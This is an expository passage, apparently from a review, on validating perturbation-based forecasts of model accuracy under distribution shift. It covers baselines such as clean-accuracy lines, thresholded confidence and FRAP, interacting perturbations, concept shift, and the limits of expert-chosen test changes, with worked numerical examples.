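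### Judging resemblance in text

People tend to judge whether perturbed text resembles real text by reading it. Gourabathina and colleagues, for instance, set the rate of stray letters this way. Their checks with physicians suggest that most labels still applied after the messages were rewritten, but don't show whether a rewritten message would mislead a language model as often, or in the same cases, as one from a patient who really has limited English. The results for snow and fog suggest that judging this by eye is unreliable.

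Comparing real messages from different groups of patients wouldn't settle it either, because the groups may differ in their complaints as well as in their writing. A clinic could instead take real messages from patients with limited English and have an editor put them into standard English without changing the medical content. The difference in a model's accuracy between the two versions shows how much the patients' own writing affects it. If the artificial rewrites cause a similar loss and rank several models in the same order, the clinic has a reason to trust them that doesn't depend on how realistic they seem. A few hundred messages would be enough to detect a loss as large as GPT-4o's 10-point drop with the colourful tone, but not a loss of 1 or 2 points.

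## What a successful forecast has to show

A clinic can compare artificial rewrites with its patients' real messages to check whether both reduce accuracy by a similar amount, or whether several models rank in the same order on both. The rewrites could pass either check and fail the other, so predicting accuracy, ranking models and ranking conditions each require separate evidence.

Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, tested how well twelve label-free scores rank conditions for one model and rank models under one shift. One score, the average *energy*, measures confidence from a network's raw outputs before they become probabilities. For a DenseNet, its squared correlation with accuracy across the perturbed test sets of ImageNet-C was 0.976. But when it was used to rank different networks on ImageNetV2, its rank correlation with their true accuracies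 was −0.23. A likely reason is that the scale of the raw outputs can differ greatly between equally accurate networks, though it stays the same for one network across conditions.

### A perfect correlation with a 20-point error

Suppose a perturbation test predicts that a model's accuracy under four conditions will be 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%, and the observed accuracies are 60%, 50%, 40% and 30%. The correlation between predicted and observed accuracy is 1, but each prediction is 20 points too high. A hospital that requires an accuracy of at least 55% would use these predictions to accept the model for the first three conditions, but the model meets the requirement only in the first.

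Someone who ignored the test and predicted 45% every time would have a forecast error of only 10 points, but those predictions couldn't rank anything. A validation study therefore has to report both a correlation and an error. It should also report the average error with its sign, which is +20 points for the test. Subtracting 20 points corrects the forecasts if they are all 20 points too high, but no single correction helps if half are 20 points too high and half are 20 points too low.

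### Removing clean accuracy

Two accuracies can also correlate only because both follow clean accuracy, as the sceptics point out. Four invented models show how to check for this, with accuracies in per cent:

| Model | Clean | Synthetic shift | Natural shift | Synthetic, minus expected | Natural, minus expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 42 | 49 | +2 | −1 |
| B | 70 | 48 | 63 | −2 | +3 |
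| C | 80 | 58 | 67 | −2 | −3 |
| D | 90 | 72 | 81 | +2 | +1 |

The expected values come from straight lines fitted to clean accuracy. On average, a model loses 20 points under the synthetic shift and 10 under the natural one. The two shifted accuracies have a correlation of 0.965, but this does not validate the forecast, because clean accuracy accounts for it. Correlating the deviations in the last two columns removes the effect of clean accuracy. The products of these deviations are −2, −6, +6 and +2, which add up to zero, so the remaining correlation is zero.

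The correction that the previous section applied to the weather scores gives the same result. In its general form, with $s$ for synthetic, $n$ for natural and $c$ for clean, it is

$$r_{sn\cdot c} = \frac{r_{sn} - r_{sc}\,r_{nc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sc}^2)(1-r_{nc}^2)}} = \frac{0.965 - 0.984 \times 0.981}{\sqrt{(1-0.984^2)(1-0.981^2)}} \approx 0$$

Between two candidates with the same clean accuracy, this test would be no better than a coin toss.

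In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) scored 13 networks by how steady their predictions stayed under six mild perturbations, such as a slight rotation or blur. The networks' clean accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.99 with their accuracy on stronger perturbations. Once the team controlled for clean accuracy, the steadiness score had a correlation of only 0.08 with accuracy on those stronger perturbations. Both the score and the target were based on synthetic perturbations, which should have favoured the score.

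### What a team could have predicted anyway

The simplest baseline is to assume that accuracy won't drop. If clean accuracy in the first example was 85% in all four conditions, this assumption is off by 40 points on average, so the perturbation test halved the error. A forecast error of 3 points is impressive when accuracy falls by 30 points, but if accuracy falls by only 2, assuming no drop would have been more accurate.

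Predicting the new accuracy from clean accuracy is a harder baseline to beat. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the earlier result for ImageNet classifiers to more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. Under many shifts, accuracy again follows clean accuracy along a line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{target}}) = m\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{clean}}) + b$$

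$\Phi^{-1}$ converts an accuracy into the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left. This stretches the scale near 0 and 1, much like the log-odds scale of Taori and colleagues. The slope $m$ and intercept $b$ differ between shifts, so the line must be refitted for each shift.

Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise in a simple model. The examples of two classes form two round clouds of points, and the shift reduces the distance between the clouds to 0.7 times its original value without changing their spread. The slope is then 0.7 and the intercept about 0, so a classifier with 95% clean accuracy drops to about 87.5%, and one with 90% drops to about 81.5%. The shift may also push the clouds in a random direction, but this has little effect when there are many features and the direction is unrelated to the classifiers being compared.

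The fit on real data is often very close. The squared correlation was 0.984 for 162 models on satellite images from later years, almost as high as on ImageNetV2. A perturbation test can add almost nothing to the ranking of models under such shifts. It could still help to predict how far accuracy will fall, because a developer can fit the line only with labelled target results for other models. (*Agreement-on-the-Line* offers a way around this. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) estimates the line from how often pairs of models agree with each other, which takes no labels.)

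The linear relation between clean and shifted accuracy fails under some shifts, and perturbation tests can be more useful there. Miller and colleagues tested models trained to detect breast cancer in tissue slides from the Camelyon17 dataset. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and scanned the tissue, and a pathologist could name both changes in advance. If a test with simulated stains could distinguish the models near 50% from those near 95%, it would clearly be a better forecast than clean accuracy.

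Noise can also break the line. When the team added random noise to small photographs, the squared correlation was 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the photographs, so that neighbouring pixels varied together as they do in real pictures. This fits their model of the two clouds, in which the line depends on the shift not changing the clouds' shape.

The relationship between clean accuracy and accuracy after a shift can even reverse. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that when training data contain wrong labels and many irrelevant features, models with higher clean accuracy can do worse after a shift. Roughly, a model has to use irrelevant features to memorize wrong labels, and this may barely reduce its accuracy until a shift changes those features. A buyer who relied on clean accuracy would then choose the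 model that does worst after the shift.

### Thresholded confidence

If unlabelled target data exist, a perturbation forecast also has to beat the estimators that use them. *Average thresholded confidence*, the ATC of Garg and colleagues that appeared in the tabular tests, is a good baseline because it takes only a few lines of code:

1. Give each held-out source example a score for how certain the model is. This can be its confidence or its negative entropy, which is highest when the model puts all the probability on one class.
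2. Choose a threshold so that the share of held-out examples above it equals the clean accuracy.
3. Compute the same score for the unlabelled target examples. The share above the threshold is the forecast.

Suppose a model gets 880 of 1,000 held-out examples right and 120 wrong. The threshold lies just above the 120th-lowest confidence score. If 250 of 1,000 target examples score below it, the forecast is 75% accuracy. RoboART sets its threshold by nearly the same rule but uses unfamiliarity instead of confidence.

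In tests by Garg and colleagues, ATC with negative entropy was off by 0.8 points on average on natural shifts of ImageNet, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. On satellite images, the errors were 2.7 and 12.8 points. The researchers had first rescaled the confidences to match accuracy on source data. ATC did much worse when the target contained new kinds of object within known classes, such as dog breeds absent from training. Its errors on four such datasets ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points.

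Unlabelled data can't always show how accurate a model will be after a shift. Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients have a disease, and a scan shows a spot in 90% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones. A model that diagnoses the disease whenever there is a spot is right 90% of the time. At a new hospital, the share of scans with a spot rises from 18% to 34%. If the disease has become more common and looks the same as before, the model is still right 90% of the time. If the chance of disease given a spot has stayed at 50%, its accuracy falls to 82%. The scans are identical in both cases, so no estimator that uses only the scans can be right in both. Garg and colleagues give a similar example. An expert who knows why there are more spots could choose between the two numbers, which is an advantage over ATC.

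### A second opinion from a foundation model

ATC relies on the model's own confidence, so it can fail when a shift makes the model confidently wrong. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* adds the predictions of a *foundation model*, a general model trained on broad data. Its method is called fused reference alignment prediction (FRAP). Most of the experiments use CLIP, which matches images with written descriptions, as the foundation model.

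CLIP's raw scores give nearly the same probability to every class, so FRAP first sharpens or flattens them to match the tested model's probabilities as closely as possible over the whole unlabelled batch. For each image, it then averages the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model, and uses the result as a reference. FRAP multiplies the tested model's probability for each class by the reference's and adds up the products. From there it works like ATC, with a threshold set on labelled source data.

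Suppose the tested model gives a picture a 90% chance of being a cat and a 10% chance of being a dog. If CLIP gives 80% for cat, the reference is 85% cat and the score is 0.78. If CLIP gives 80% for dog, the reference is 57% cat and the score is 0.56. With a threshold of 0.7, FRAP would count the prediction as right in the first case and wrong in the second. ATC would treat both cases alike, because the tested model's confidence is 90% in both.

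Over 18 combinations of dataset and shift, FRAP's average error was 6.5 points, compared with 8.5 for ATC and 6.7 for COTT, a method that compares the distribution of predictions with the expected mix of classes. This table shows errors in percentage points on some of the shifts that both teams tested:

| Shift | ATC, tested by Garg and colleagues | ATC, tested alongside FRAP | FRAP with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
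| ImageNet, natural shifts | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Satellite images, later years | 2.7 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10, newly collected pictures | 2.9 | 12.7 | 2.1 |
| Handwritten digits and house numbers | 3.5 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| New kinds of animal (Living-17) | 11.4 | 9.3 | 5.4 |
| New kinds of object (Nonliving-26) | 18.3 | 8.9 | 6.7 |

FRAP does best on new kinds of animals and objects, probably because CLIP has seen many of them. ATC is weakest on these shifts but does better than FRAP on the ImageNet and satellite shifts.

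FRAP's lead in the overall average is less convincing because it comes entirely from the four CIFAR results. Without them, the average errors are 6.6 points for ATC, 6.9 for FRAP and 5.2 for COTT. One of the four results doesn't involve a shift, because the "natural shift" for CIFAR-100 is the ordinary test set. ATC was off by 13 points there, although a threshold set on held-out images should be nearly right on more images from the same source. Perhaps the threshold came from images the networks had already seen in training. The team also included networks saved partway through training, which may explain why ATC's errors differ so much between the two studies. A developer who wants to know how well a baseline works should run it on her own model instead of relying on a published error.

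Perturbations can also make an estimator that needs no labels more useful. Deng and colleagues computed the *nuclear norm* of a model's predictions, which is high when the model is confident and its answers cover many classes. They fitted a line from this number to a DenseNet's accuracy on perturbed ImageNet pictures, and real datasets such as ImageNetV2 lay close to the line. The nuclear norm also ranked models fairly well on the cancer slides, with a rank correlation of 0.77 against 0.11 for ATC. It became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 40% as common as the most common one, which is normal in medicine.

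Kalita and Singh found the opposite with their steadiness score. When they used it in ATC instead of confidence, the error on perturbed pictures rose from 4.9 to 12.4 points.

### A validation procedure

A team that wants to show that its perturbations forecast performance could proceed as follows:

1. Before anyone sees target data, write down the perturbations, their severities and weights, the resulting forecasts, and the size of error that would count as failure.
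2. Label cases from several real sites where somebody might use the model.
3. For each site, report the forecast, the observed accuracy, the error and its 95% interval, with the same figures for every baseline.
4. Use only these sites to improve the perturbations.
5. Fix the final version, run it once on a site that nobody has looked at, and publish the result either way.

If a team doesn't write everything down first, it can adjust the severity of its fog until the forecast matches. Suppose it tries 20 settings that each have a true average error of 6 points, and chance moves each measured error by about 2 points. If the results are independent, the best setting will appear to have an error of about 2.3 points. Real settings tend to give similar results, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

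Kalita and Singh wrote down five predictions before running their experiments on attacked and unfamiliar images. Three were correct, one was partly correct, and one was wrong because averaging a model's predictions over shifted and mirrored copies of an image worked better than they expected. Readers can trust the three successes more because Kalita and Singh also reported the misses.

Their study also shows why the test sites have to differ from the ones used for tuning. They trained a combination of confidence and steadiness scores to detect a classifier's mistakes on noisy pictures. Adding steadiness raised the AUC by 0.13 when the training data included labelled pictures with the same noise, but by only 0.002 when the training data was limited to other kinds of perturbation.

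The intervals keep a team from overstating how accurate its forecast was. If a model is right on 80% of 400 labelled cases at a site, the 95% interval runs from about 76% to 84%. A forecast of 77% falls within that interval, but it could be anywhere from 1 point too high to 7 points too low. The interval should be wider if the site contributes several scans from each patient, because scans of the same patient are alike. RoboART's 20 trials per change also give much wider intervals.

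The number of sites limits the conclusion even when each site has thousands of cases. If the forecasts at five randomly chosen sites are all within 5 points, the method could still miss by more than that at 45% of sites, because a method with that failure rate would pass at all five about 5% of the time ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$). With ten sites, the limit falls to 26%. The untouched site adds only one more test, which a method that fails at a quarter of all sites would pass three times out of four. It is included to check whether the team has fitted the method too closely to the other sites.

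### Why forty models may count as five

Testing many models is easier than visiting many hospitals, and a study can produce them by training one design with different settings. But these variants add little. Miller and colleagues found that changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data mostly moved it along the line that relates clean accuracy to accuracy under the shift. A perturbation test has to predict which models depart from that line, and variants of one design tend to depart from it in the same way.

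Suppose a study tests ten variants of each of four designs, and the departures of variants with the same design have a correlation of 0.8. Ten variants are then worth about

$$\frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.8} = 1.2$$

independent models, and all forty are worth about five. If the study finds a correlation of 0.8 between forecast and result, the usual 95% interval for forty models is 0.65 to 0.89. For five it is −0.28 to 0.99, which doesn't even rule out that the test is useless.

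One unusual model can also create a correlation. In Kalita and Singh's work, the steadiness score at first seemed to predict effective robustness, with a rank correlation of 0.79. After they removed one badly trained network and refitted the line, the correlation fell to 0.19. Repeating the analysis with each model left out in turn, and then each model family, takes a few minutes and would catch most such cases.

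### Correcting a forecast with a few labels

Sometimes a team can label a few dozen target cases, which is too few to measure accuracy well but enough to improve a forecast. The two numbers can be combined by weighting each according to its precision. If the forecast is $\hat a$ with a typical error of $e$ at earlier sites, and the sample gives an accuracy of $\bar a$ with a standard error of $\sigma$, then

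$$a_{\text{combined}} = \frac{\sigma^2\,\hat a + e^2\,\bar a}{\sigma^2 + e^2}.$$

Suppose the forecast is 80%, with a typical error of 6 points, and the model gets 35 of 50 labelled cases right. The sample accuracy is 70%, with a standard error of 6.5 points. The combined estimate is 75%, with a standard error of about 4.4 points.

The forecast's typical error of 6 points also equals the standard error of an estimate from about 58 labeled cases. Matching a forecast with a typical error of 2 points would take about 525 labeled cases, while matching one with an error of 10 points would take only 21. Where a specialist can label 50 cases in an afternoon, a forecast with an error of 10 points is hardly worth the effort unless the team needs it before the site opens.

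Labels from one condition can sometimes correct the forecasts for the others. In the example with the 20-point error, a labeled sample from one condition would reveal the offset, and subtracting it would correct all four forecasts. But in the roadside-camera example only the simulated fog was too easy, so a correction learned in fog would have made the forecast for blur worse. It is safer to split the labels between at least two conditions and check that the offsets agree.

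Garg and colleagues tested how well such a correction works on a different kind of shift. They used labelled data from shifts with familiar kinds of animal to fit a linear correction for a rival estimator based on changes in average confidence. On new kinds of animal, the correction reduced that estimator's error from 24.4 to 13.3 points. ATC had an error of 10.2 points without any correction.

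## Can experts foresee the shift that matters?

A perturbation forecast can be accurate at five hospitals and fail at the sixth because of a change there that the experts didn't anticipate. Experts may also predict two changes correctly but miss their combined effect, or predict how the inputs will change but not that the correct answers will change too. Developers may have trained the model on data similar to the perturbed test data, which makes its score a poor guide to performance under other changes.

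### Changes that occur together

Suppose the roadside camera's model is right on 90% of normal frames, 85% of foggy frames and 85% of blurred ones, but on only 65% of frames with both fog and blur. (These numbers are invented and assume milder fog and blur than before.) Fog and blur each lower accuracy by 5 points on their own, so a team that tested them separately and added the losses would predict 80% accuracy on frames with both, which is 15 points too high.

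This can happen when the model has two ways of recognizing the same thing. It might identify a cyclist either by the fine detail of the wheels or by the contrast between rider and road. Blur removes the detail and fog weakens the contrast. The 90 correct answers in every 100 frames could then break down like this:

- 65 need neither cue.
- 5 need the detail.
- 5 need the contrast.
- 15 need at least one of the two.

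Either change alone costs 5 correct answers, and both together cost 25.

The error in the overall forecast is much smaller. If 30% of frames have fog and 10% have blur, adding the separate losses gives a forecast accuracy of 88%. The true figure is 87.6% if fog and blur are independent and 86.5% if blur occurs only in fog. The error matters mainly to people who need the camera to work in fog.

Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. Fifteen perturbations, each either absent or at one of five strengths, can be combined in about 470 billion ways. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, present a framework that runs only the single perturbations and the pairs, which for this list means 2,700 tests, and predicts the rest:

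1. Experts choose the perturbations and severity levels that suit the deployment.
2. The program applies every single perturbation and every pair, at all the chosen levels, to labelled test data. It records whether the model gets each altered example right.
3. It fits a random forest that predicts the chance of a right answer from the severities alone, such as fog 2, blur 4 and noise 0.
4. The forest predicts the model's accuracy for combinations of three or more perturbations.
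5. The user asks about part of the range, such as all combinations with blur above level 2, and the program averages the results for it.

Three perturbations with five levels each give 216 combinations, including the unaltered data. Skipping the 125 that involve all three perturbations cuts the work by 58%. The program also stops a test early once the accuracy settles, which raised the reduction to between 62% and 83% on four of the five tasks the team tried.

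If perturbations acted independently, the forest would be unnecessary. Arif and colleagues multiply the accuracies in that case, so 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.504. When the model also makes mistakes on unaltered data, the product counts those mistakes more than once, and for two perturbations dividing by the clean accuracy corrects this:

$$a_{12} = \frac{a_1\,a_2}{a_0} = \frac{0.85 \times 0.85}{0.90} = 0.80$$

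In the camera example, the observed accuracy is 0.65. With 1,000 frames, the standard error is about 0.013, so one paired test is enough to show that fog and blur interact.

The team checked its predictions by running all the combinations on five tasks: reading digits, classifying small photographs, detecting objects in street scenes, recognizing traffic signs, and judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Over 90% of the predictions for three perturbations were within 10 points, but this figure overstates their accuracy because it includes the single and paired tests from which the forest had learned. In a harder check, on the 27 combinations with all three perturbations at level 3 or above, the predicted average was off by at most 10.9 points on any task. That is accurate enough to give a useful warning of trouble, but too imprecise to approve a deployment with a margin of 5 points.

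The random forest is fitted on accuracies under single perturbations and pairs, and it can't predict an accuracy below the lowest of these. Suppose a model can recognize a road sign by its shape, colour or lettering alone. Removing any one or two of these cues would then be harmless, but removing all three would make the model fail completely. The forest would predict no drop. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such effects, and they found that adding some tests that combine three perturbations improved the predictions. An expert who knows which cue each perturbation removes can choose those tests.

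Combinations of perturbations also need separate label checks, since a sign may stay legible under each of four perturbations but become illegible when all four are applied together. The team tried to screen out illegible pictures with an automatic measure of image quality, but some pictures with equal scores were recognizable and others weren't, so people still have to check the pictures themselves.

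The program's averages aren't forecasts either, because they count every combination equally. All three perturbations are present in 58% of the full set of 216 combinations, which would be unusual in deployment. The operator still has to weight the combinations by how likely each one is. Arif and colleagues also say that their framework is for exploring a given family of perturbations, not for discovering new ones.

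### When the right answers change

Label-preserving perturbations can't simulate concept shift, in which the correct answer for the same input changes. The method of Cai and colleagues measures how much of a performance drop comes from concept shift and how much from changed inputs. It needs labelled cases from the target distribution, so it can explain a drop but not forecast one.

The idea is to compare the model's performance in both places on the same kinds of input. Let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's average loss on input $x$ in the source $P$ and the target $Q$, and let $S$ be a distribution that favours inputs common in both. The change in loss is then

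$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = \big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P] + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big).$$

The middle term is the concept shift, and the first and third terms come from changes in the inputs. To approximate $S$, the team trains a classifier to tell source cases from target cases and gives more weight to cases the classifier can't confidently assign to either group.

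Here is an invented example with two age groups:

| Age | Share in source | Share in target | Error in source | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 80% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 65 or over | 20% | 80% | 30% | 40% |

The model's error rises from 14% to 36%. $S$ weights the two groups equally, which gives an error of 20% with the source's labels and 30% with the target's. Of the 22-point rise, 12 points come from changed inputs (6 between the source and $S$, and 6 between $S$ and the target) and 10 from concept shift. An expert who predicted the new age mix perfectly but missed the concept shift would have forecast an error of 26%, 10 points too low.

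The method attributed much of the employment model's 9-point loss between West Virginia and Maryland to concept shift. The cause was that the model's inputs did not include education, which affects whether somebody has a job and tends to be higher in Maryland. When Cai and colleagues added it, the model's accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%. An expert who can name the missing variable can thus turn a concept shift into a change of inputs, which a test can imitate, but Cai and colleagues knew what was missing because they had deliberately left it out.

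Concept shift seems to be the usual cause of large drops in tabular data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied the same method to 169 pairs of source and target, mostly different places, where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87.2% of the pairs, concept shift accounted for over half of the drop. (The paper's introduction puts the share of drops due mainly to concept shift at 80%.) These are some of the individual shifts they examined:

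| Data and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to concept shift | Points due to concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi journeys, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 16.1 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 13.0 |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 10.2 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 9.2 |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.8 |

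The last column, the product of the two before it, approximates the error of a forecast that predicts the new inputs exactly but keeps the old labels. That error would be large for a move to a new place but fairly small for the same places seven years later.

Clean accuracy, the baseline that was hard to beat for images, doesn't predict much here. Across many versions of 22 algorithms, its squared correlation with target accuracy was 0.04 for the accident data and 0.19 for income in Puerto Rico, compared with 0.75 for the shift from 2010 to 2017.

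The 169 pairs are not independent evidence, because they come from seven settings and many share a source. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025), an enlarged version of the same study, covers eight datasets and 172 pairs, and concept shift is again the most common kind. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the reason, and *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) suggests the same. A census record omits most of what determines a person's income, whereas a photograph of a dog usually contains everything needed to label it. Perturbation is therefore a more promising way to forecast performance on images than on tables.

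Perturbations can still reproduce some of what this method counts as concept shift. Cai and colleagues include changes in measurement error among the causes of concept shift, and the database fault in the music-streaming example is such a change. The fault changes what one can infer about a subscriber from a recorded zero, but a developer can simulate it because the old labels are still correct.

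For other concept shifts, an expert could change the labels along with the inputs. To simulate subscribers losing interest, she could lower their recorded listening and relabel some of them as about to leave. The forecast would then depend on her guess of how many to relabel.

Labelling a small sample from the target may be a better use of an expert's time, and Liu and colleagues found such data very helpful. To decide which cases to label, they fit one model to the source and one to the target, weighting both towards inputs found in both places, and use a shallow decision tree to find where the models disagree. Between California and Puerto Rico, the models disagreed substantially about college-educated people who worked in business or education. An expert might be able to explain why, and a team with money for a few hundred labels could spend it on that group.

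### Training on something close to the test

A developer who knows the experts' list of perturbations can train the model on them. This is sensible if the perturbations are faithful, since a model that will face fog should learn from foggy pictures. But a good score on those perturbations then reveals little about how the model will handle changes that aren't on the list. Researchers usually exclude the test perturbations from the training data, but *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) shows that this is not enough.

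Training networks on small photographs with geometric changes helped them a lot on motion blur, which none of them had seen, but training with colour changes didn't help. The training method overlays several altered copies of a picture, and slightly shifted copies look much like motion blur.

To measure this similarity, they describe each alteration $t$ by $f(t)$, the average change it causes in a network's internal representation of a picture. The distance between a training method and a test perturbation is then

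$$d = \min_{a \in A} \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \big\|,$$

where $A$ is a large sample of the alterations used in training and $c$ is a random instance of the test perturbation. The formula takes the closest alteration instead of an average because a few similar pictures are enough. When the team trained a network on a mixture of motion blur and *impulse noise* (scattered extreme pixels), its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained that noise.

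They tried this distance on 512 training methods, one for every subset of nine basic alterations. The distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the networks' error for 12 of the 15 perturbations in a small-image version of ImageNet-C, but not for brightness.

The team then built a new test from perturbations unlike those in ImageNet-C. They wrote 30, including warps, sparkles and chequerboards, and kept the ten that were furthest from ImageNet-C, with strengths that made them about equally hard for an ordinary network. This table shows how much each training method lowered a ResNet-50's error, in percentage points:

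| Training method | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

(The two DeepAugment networks were published ones with different training settings, so their gains are less exact.)

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of a picture, and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C. On the new perturbations, AugMix still clearly helps, but Patch Gaussian hardly does. Someone who saw only the ImageNet-C results couldn't have known this. The new test doesn't seem to be harder in general, because five networks that rely mainly on other techniques showed no consistent loss. Still, over half of the largest gain carried over, so training on distortions did teach the networks something general.

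Later studies extend this result without repeating the experiment. *ImageNet-D* (2024) uses an image generator to make pictures of objects and tests classifiers on them. On these pictures, AugMix, DeepAugment and two other methods that improved scores on ImageNet-C did about as well as ordinary training, or worse.

Training on pictures from the web makes exposure to test distortions much harder to avoid. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that large web collections already contain blur, noise and compression, so it's unclear whether a recent model's high score on ImageNet-C reflects general ability or familiarity. They designed six distortions that are rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. The scores of nine models trained on web data had a standard deviation of about 27 points on these distortions, compared with about 10 on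 older tests.

A perturbation that resembles a model's training data can still be useful for forecasting. A model that has learned from millions of blurry photographs may cope with a blurry camera, and few operators expect their cameras to produce mosaics. Familiarity is a problem only when somebody treats a score on blur as evidence about untested changes.

Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting perturbations like data, with some for development and a dissimilar set for the final test. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) follow part of this advice in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*. They report results on both kinds of perturbation, and the random-noise training they use for comparison excludes the types of noise in the tests. *MedMNIST-C* (2024) offers its simulated faults in medical images for training as well as testing. If a supplier trained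 a model on these faults, a hospital would need other perturbations, or real scans, to find out how the model handles unfamiliar ones.

An expert can split her own list in the same way, but then the model doesn't learn from some of the changes she expects. The developer could train on the whole list after the test, but nobody would have tested that final model on unfamiliar changes.

### Changes that nobody listed

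The evidence is thinnest on whether experts think of the right changes. Cai and colleagues mention a sepsis model, made by Epic and used by hundreds of American hospitals, that performed substantially worse in practice than the company had claimed. A stress test ought to predict such a failure, but Cai and colleagues don't say whether anyone had run one or what caused the drop.

The studies discussed so far don't compare the causes of failure that experts predicted before a deployment with those that investigators found afterwards. Majumdar and colleagues, for example, listed twelve changes to a robot's surroundings and then made those same twelve changes in the laboratory. This tests the forecasts for the listed changes, but not whether the list includes the changes that actually cause failures in deployment.

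Testing whether experts can foresee the shift that matters would be fairly simple. Before deployment, experts at several sites would list the changes they expected to reduce accuracy. Investigators who hadn't seen the lists would later work out why accuracy fell. Suppose it fell by 12 points at one hospital, with 4 points due to a new scanner, 2 to noisier images and 6 to a change in which patients doctors send for scans. If the experts had listed the first two causes, they would have foreseen two of the three causes but only half of the drop. The study would also have to limit the length of the lists, because otherwise experts could cover every cause by listing every possible change.

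Before deployment, a team can roughly estimate how many possible changes its experts have missed by asking two of them to write lists separately. Suppose one names 12 changes and the other names 10, with 6 in common. The second expert has named half of the first one's list. If she has also named half of all possible changes, there are about 20 in total, and the two experts have named 16 of them. The estimate of 20 is probably too low, because experts with similar training tend to overlook the same things, so an engineer and a nurse would make a better pair than two engineers.

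Defenders of expert-designed perturbations can reply that a list doesn't have to be complete at the start, because each incident can add to it. The faults in Jenga came from its developers' experience with systems in use. Incident records can also show roughly how incomplete a list is. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next incident will have a new cause is the number of causes seen exactly once divided by the number of incidents. For a log of 60 incidents with 9 causes seen only once, the estimated chance is 15%.

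Choosing perturbations from incident logs works only if future incidents resemble past ones, which is doubtful at a new site. Logs also omit failures that nobody noticed. An engineer soon notices a garbled column, but a gradual concept shift may go unrecorded until labels arrive. A performance predictor sometimes still works when the data contain errors that weren't among the chosen perturbations, although the tests of this used artificial errors.

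Defenders can also present the forecast as conditional: the accuracy will be 84% *if* nothing changes except what is on the list. The effect of unlisted changes then has simple limits. If they affect a share $u$ of cases and the forecast $\hat a$ is right for the rest, the overall accuracy $a$ satisfies

$$(1-u)\,\hat a \;\le\; a \;\le\; (1-u)\,\hat a + u.$$

With $\hat a = 0.84$ and $u = 0.05$, accuracy after the shift is between 0.80 and 0.85. With $u = 0.30$, it is between 0.59 and 0.89, a range too wide to be useful. A conditional forecast is therefore informative when unlisted changes are rare, but a concept shift may affect almost every case.

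The condition also makes it easy to excuse a bad forecast, because something unlisted will have changed at almost any site. To prevent this, the team has to state in advance what would breach the condition, such as camera noise above a certain level or more than 5% of ages missing. If accuracy turns out to be 70% and no limit was exceeded, the forecast was wrong. The operator can check most of these limits without labels, but needs labelled cases from the new site to tell whether the right answers have changed.
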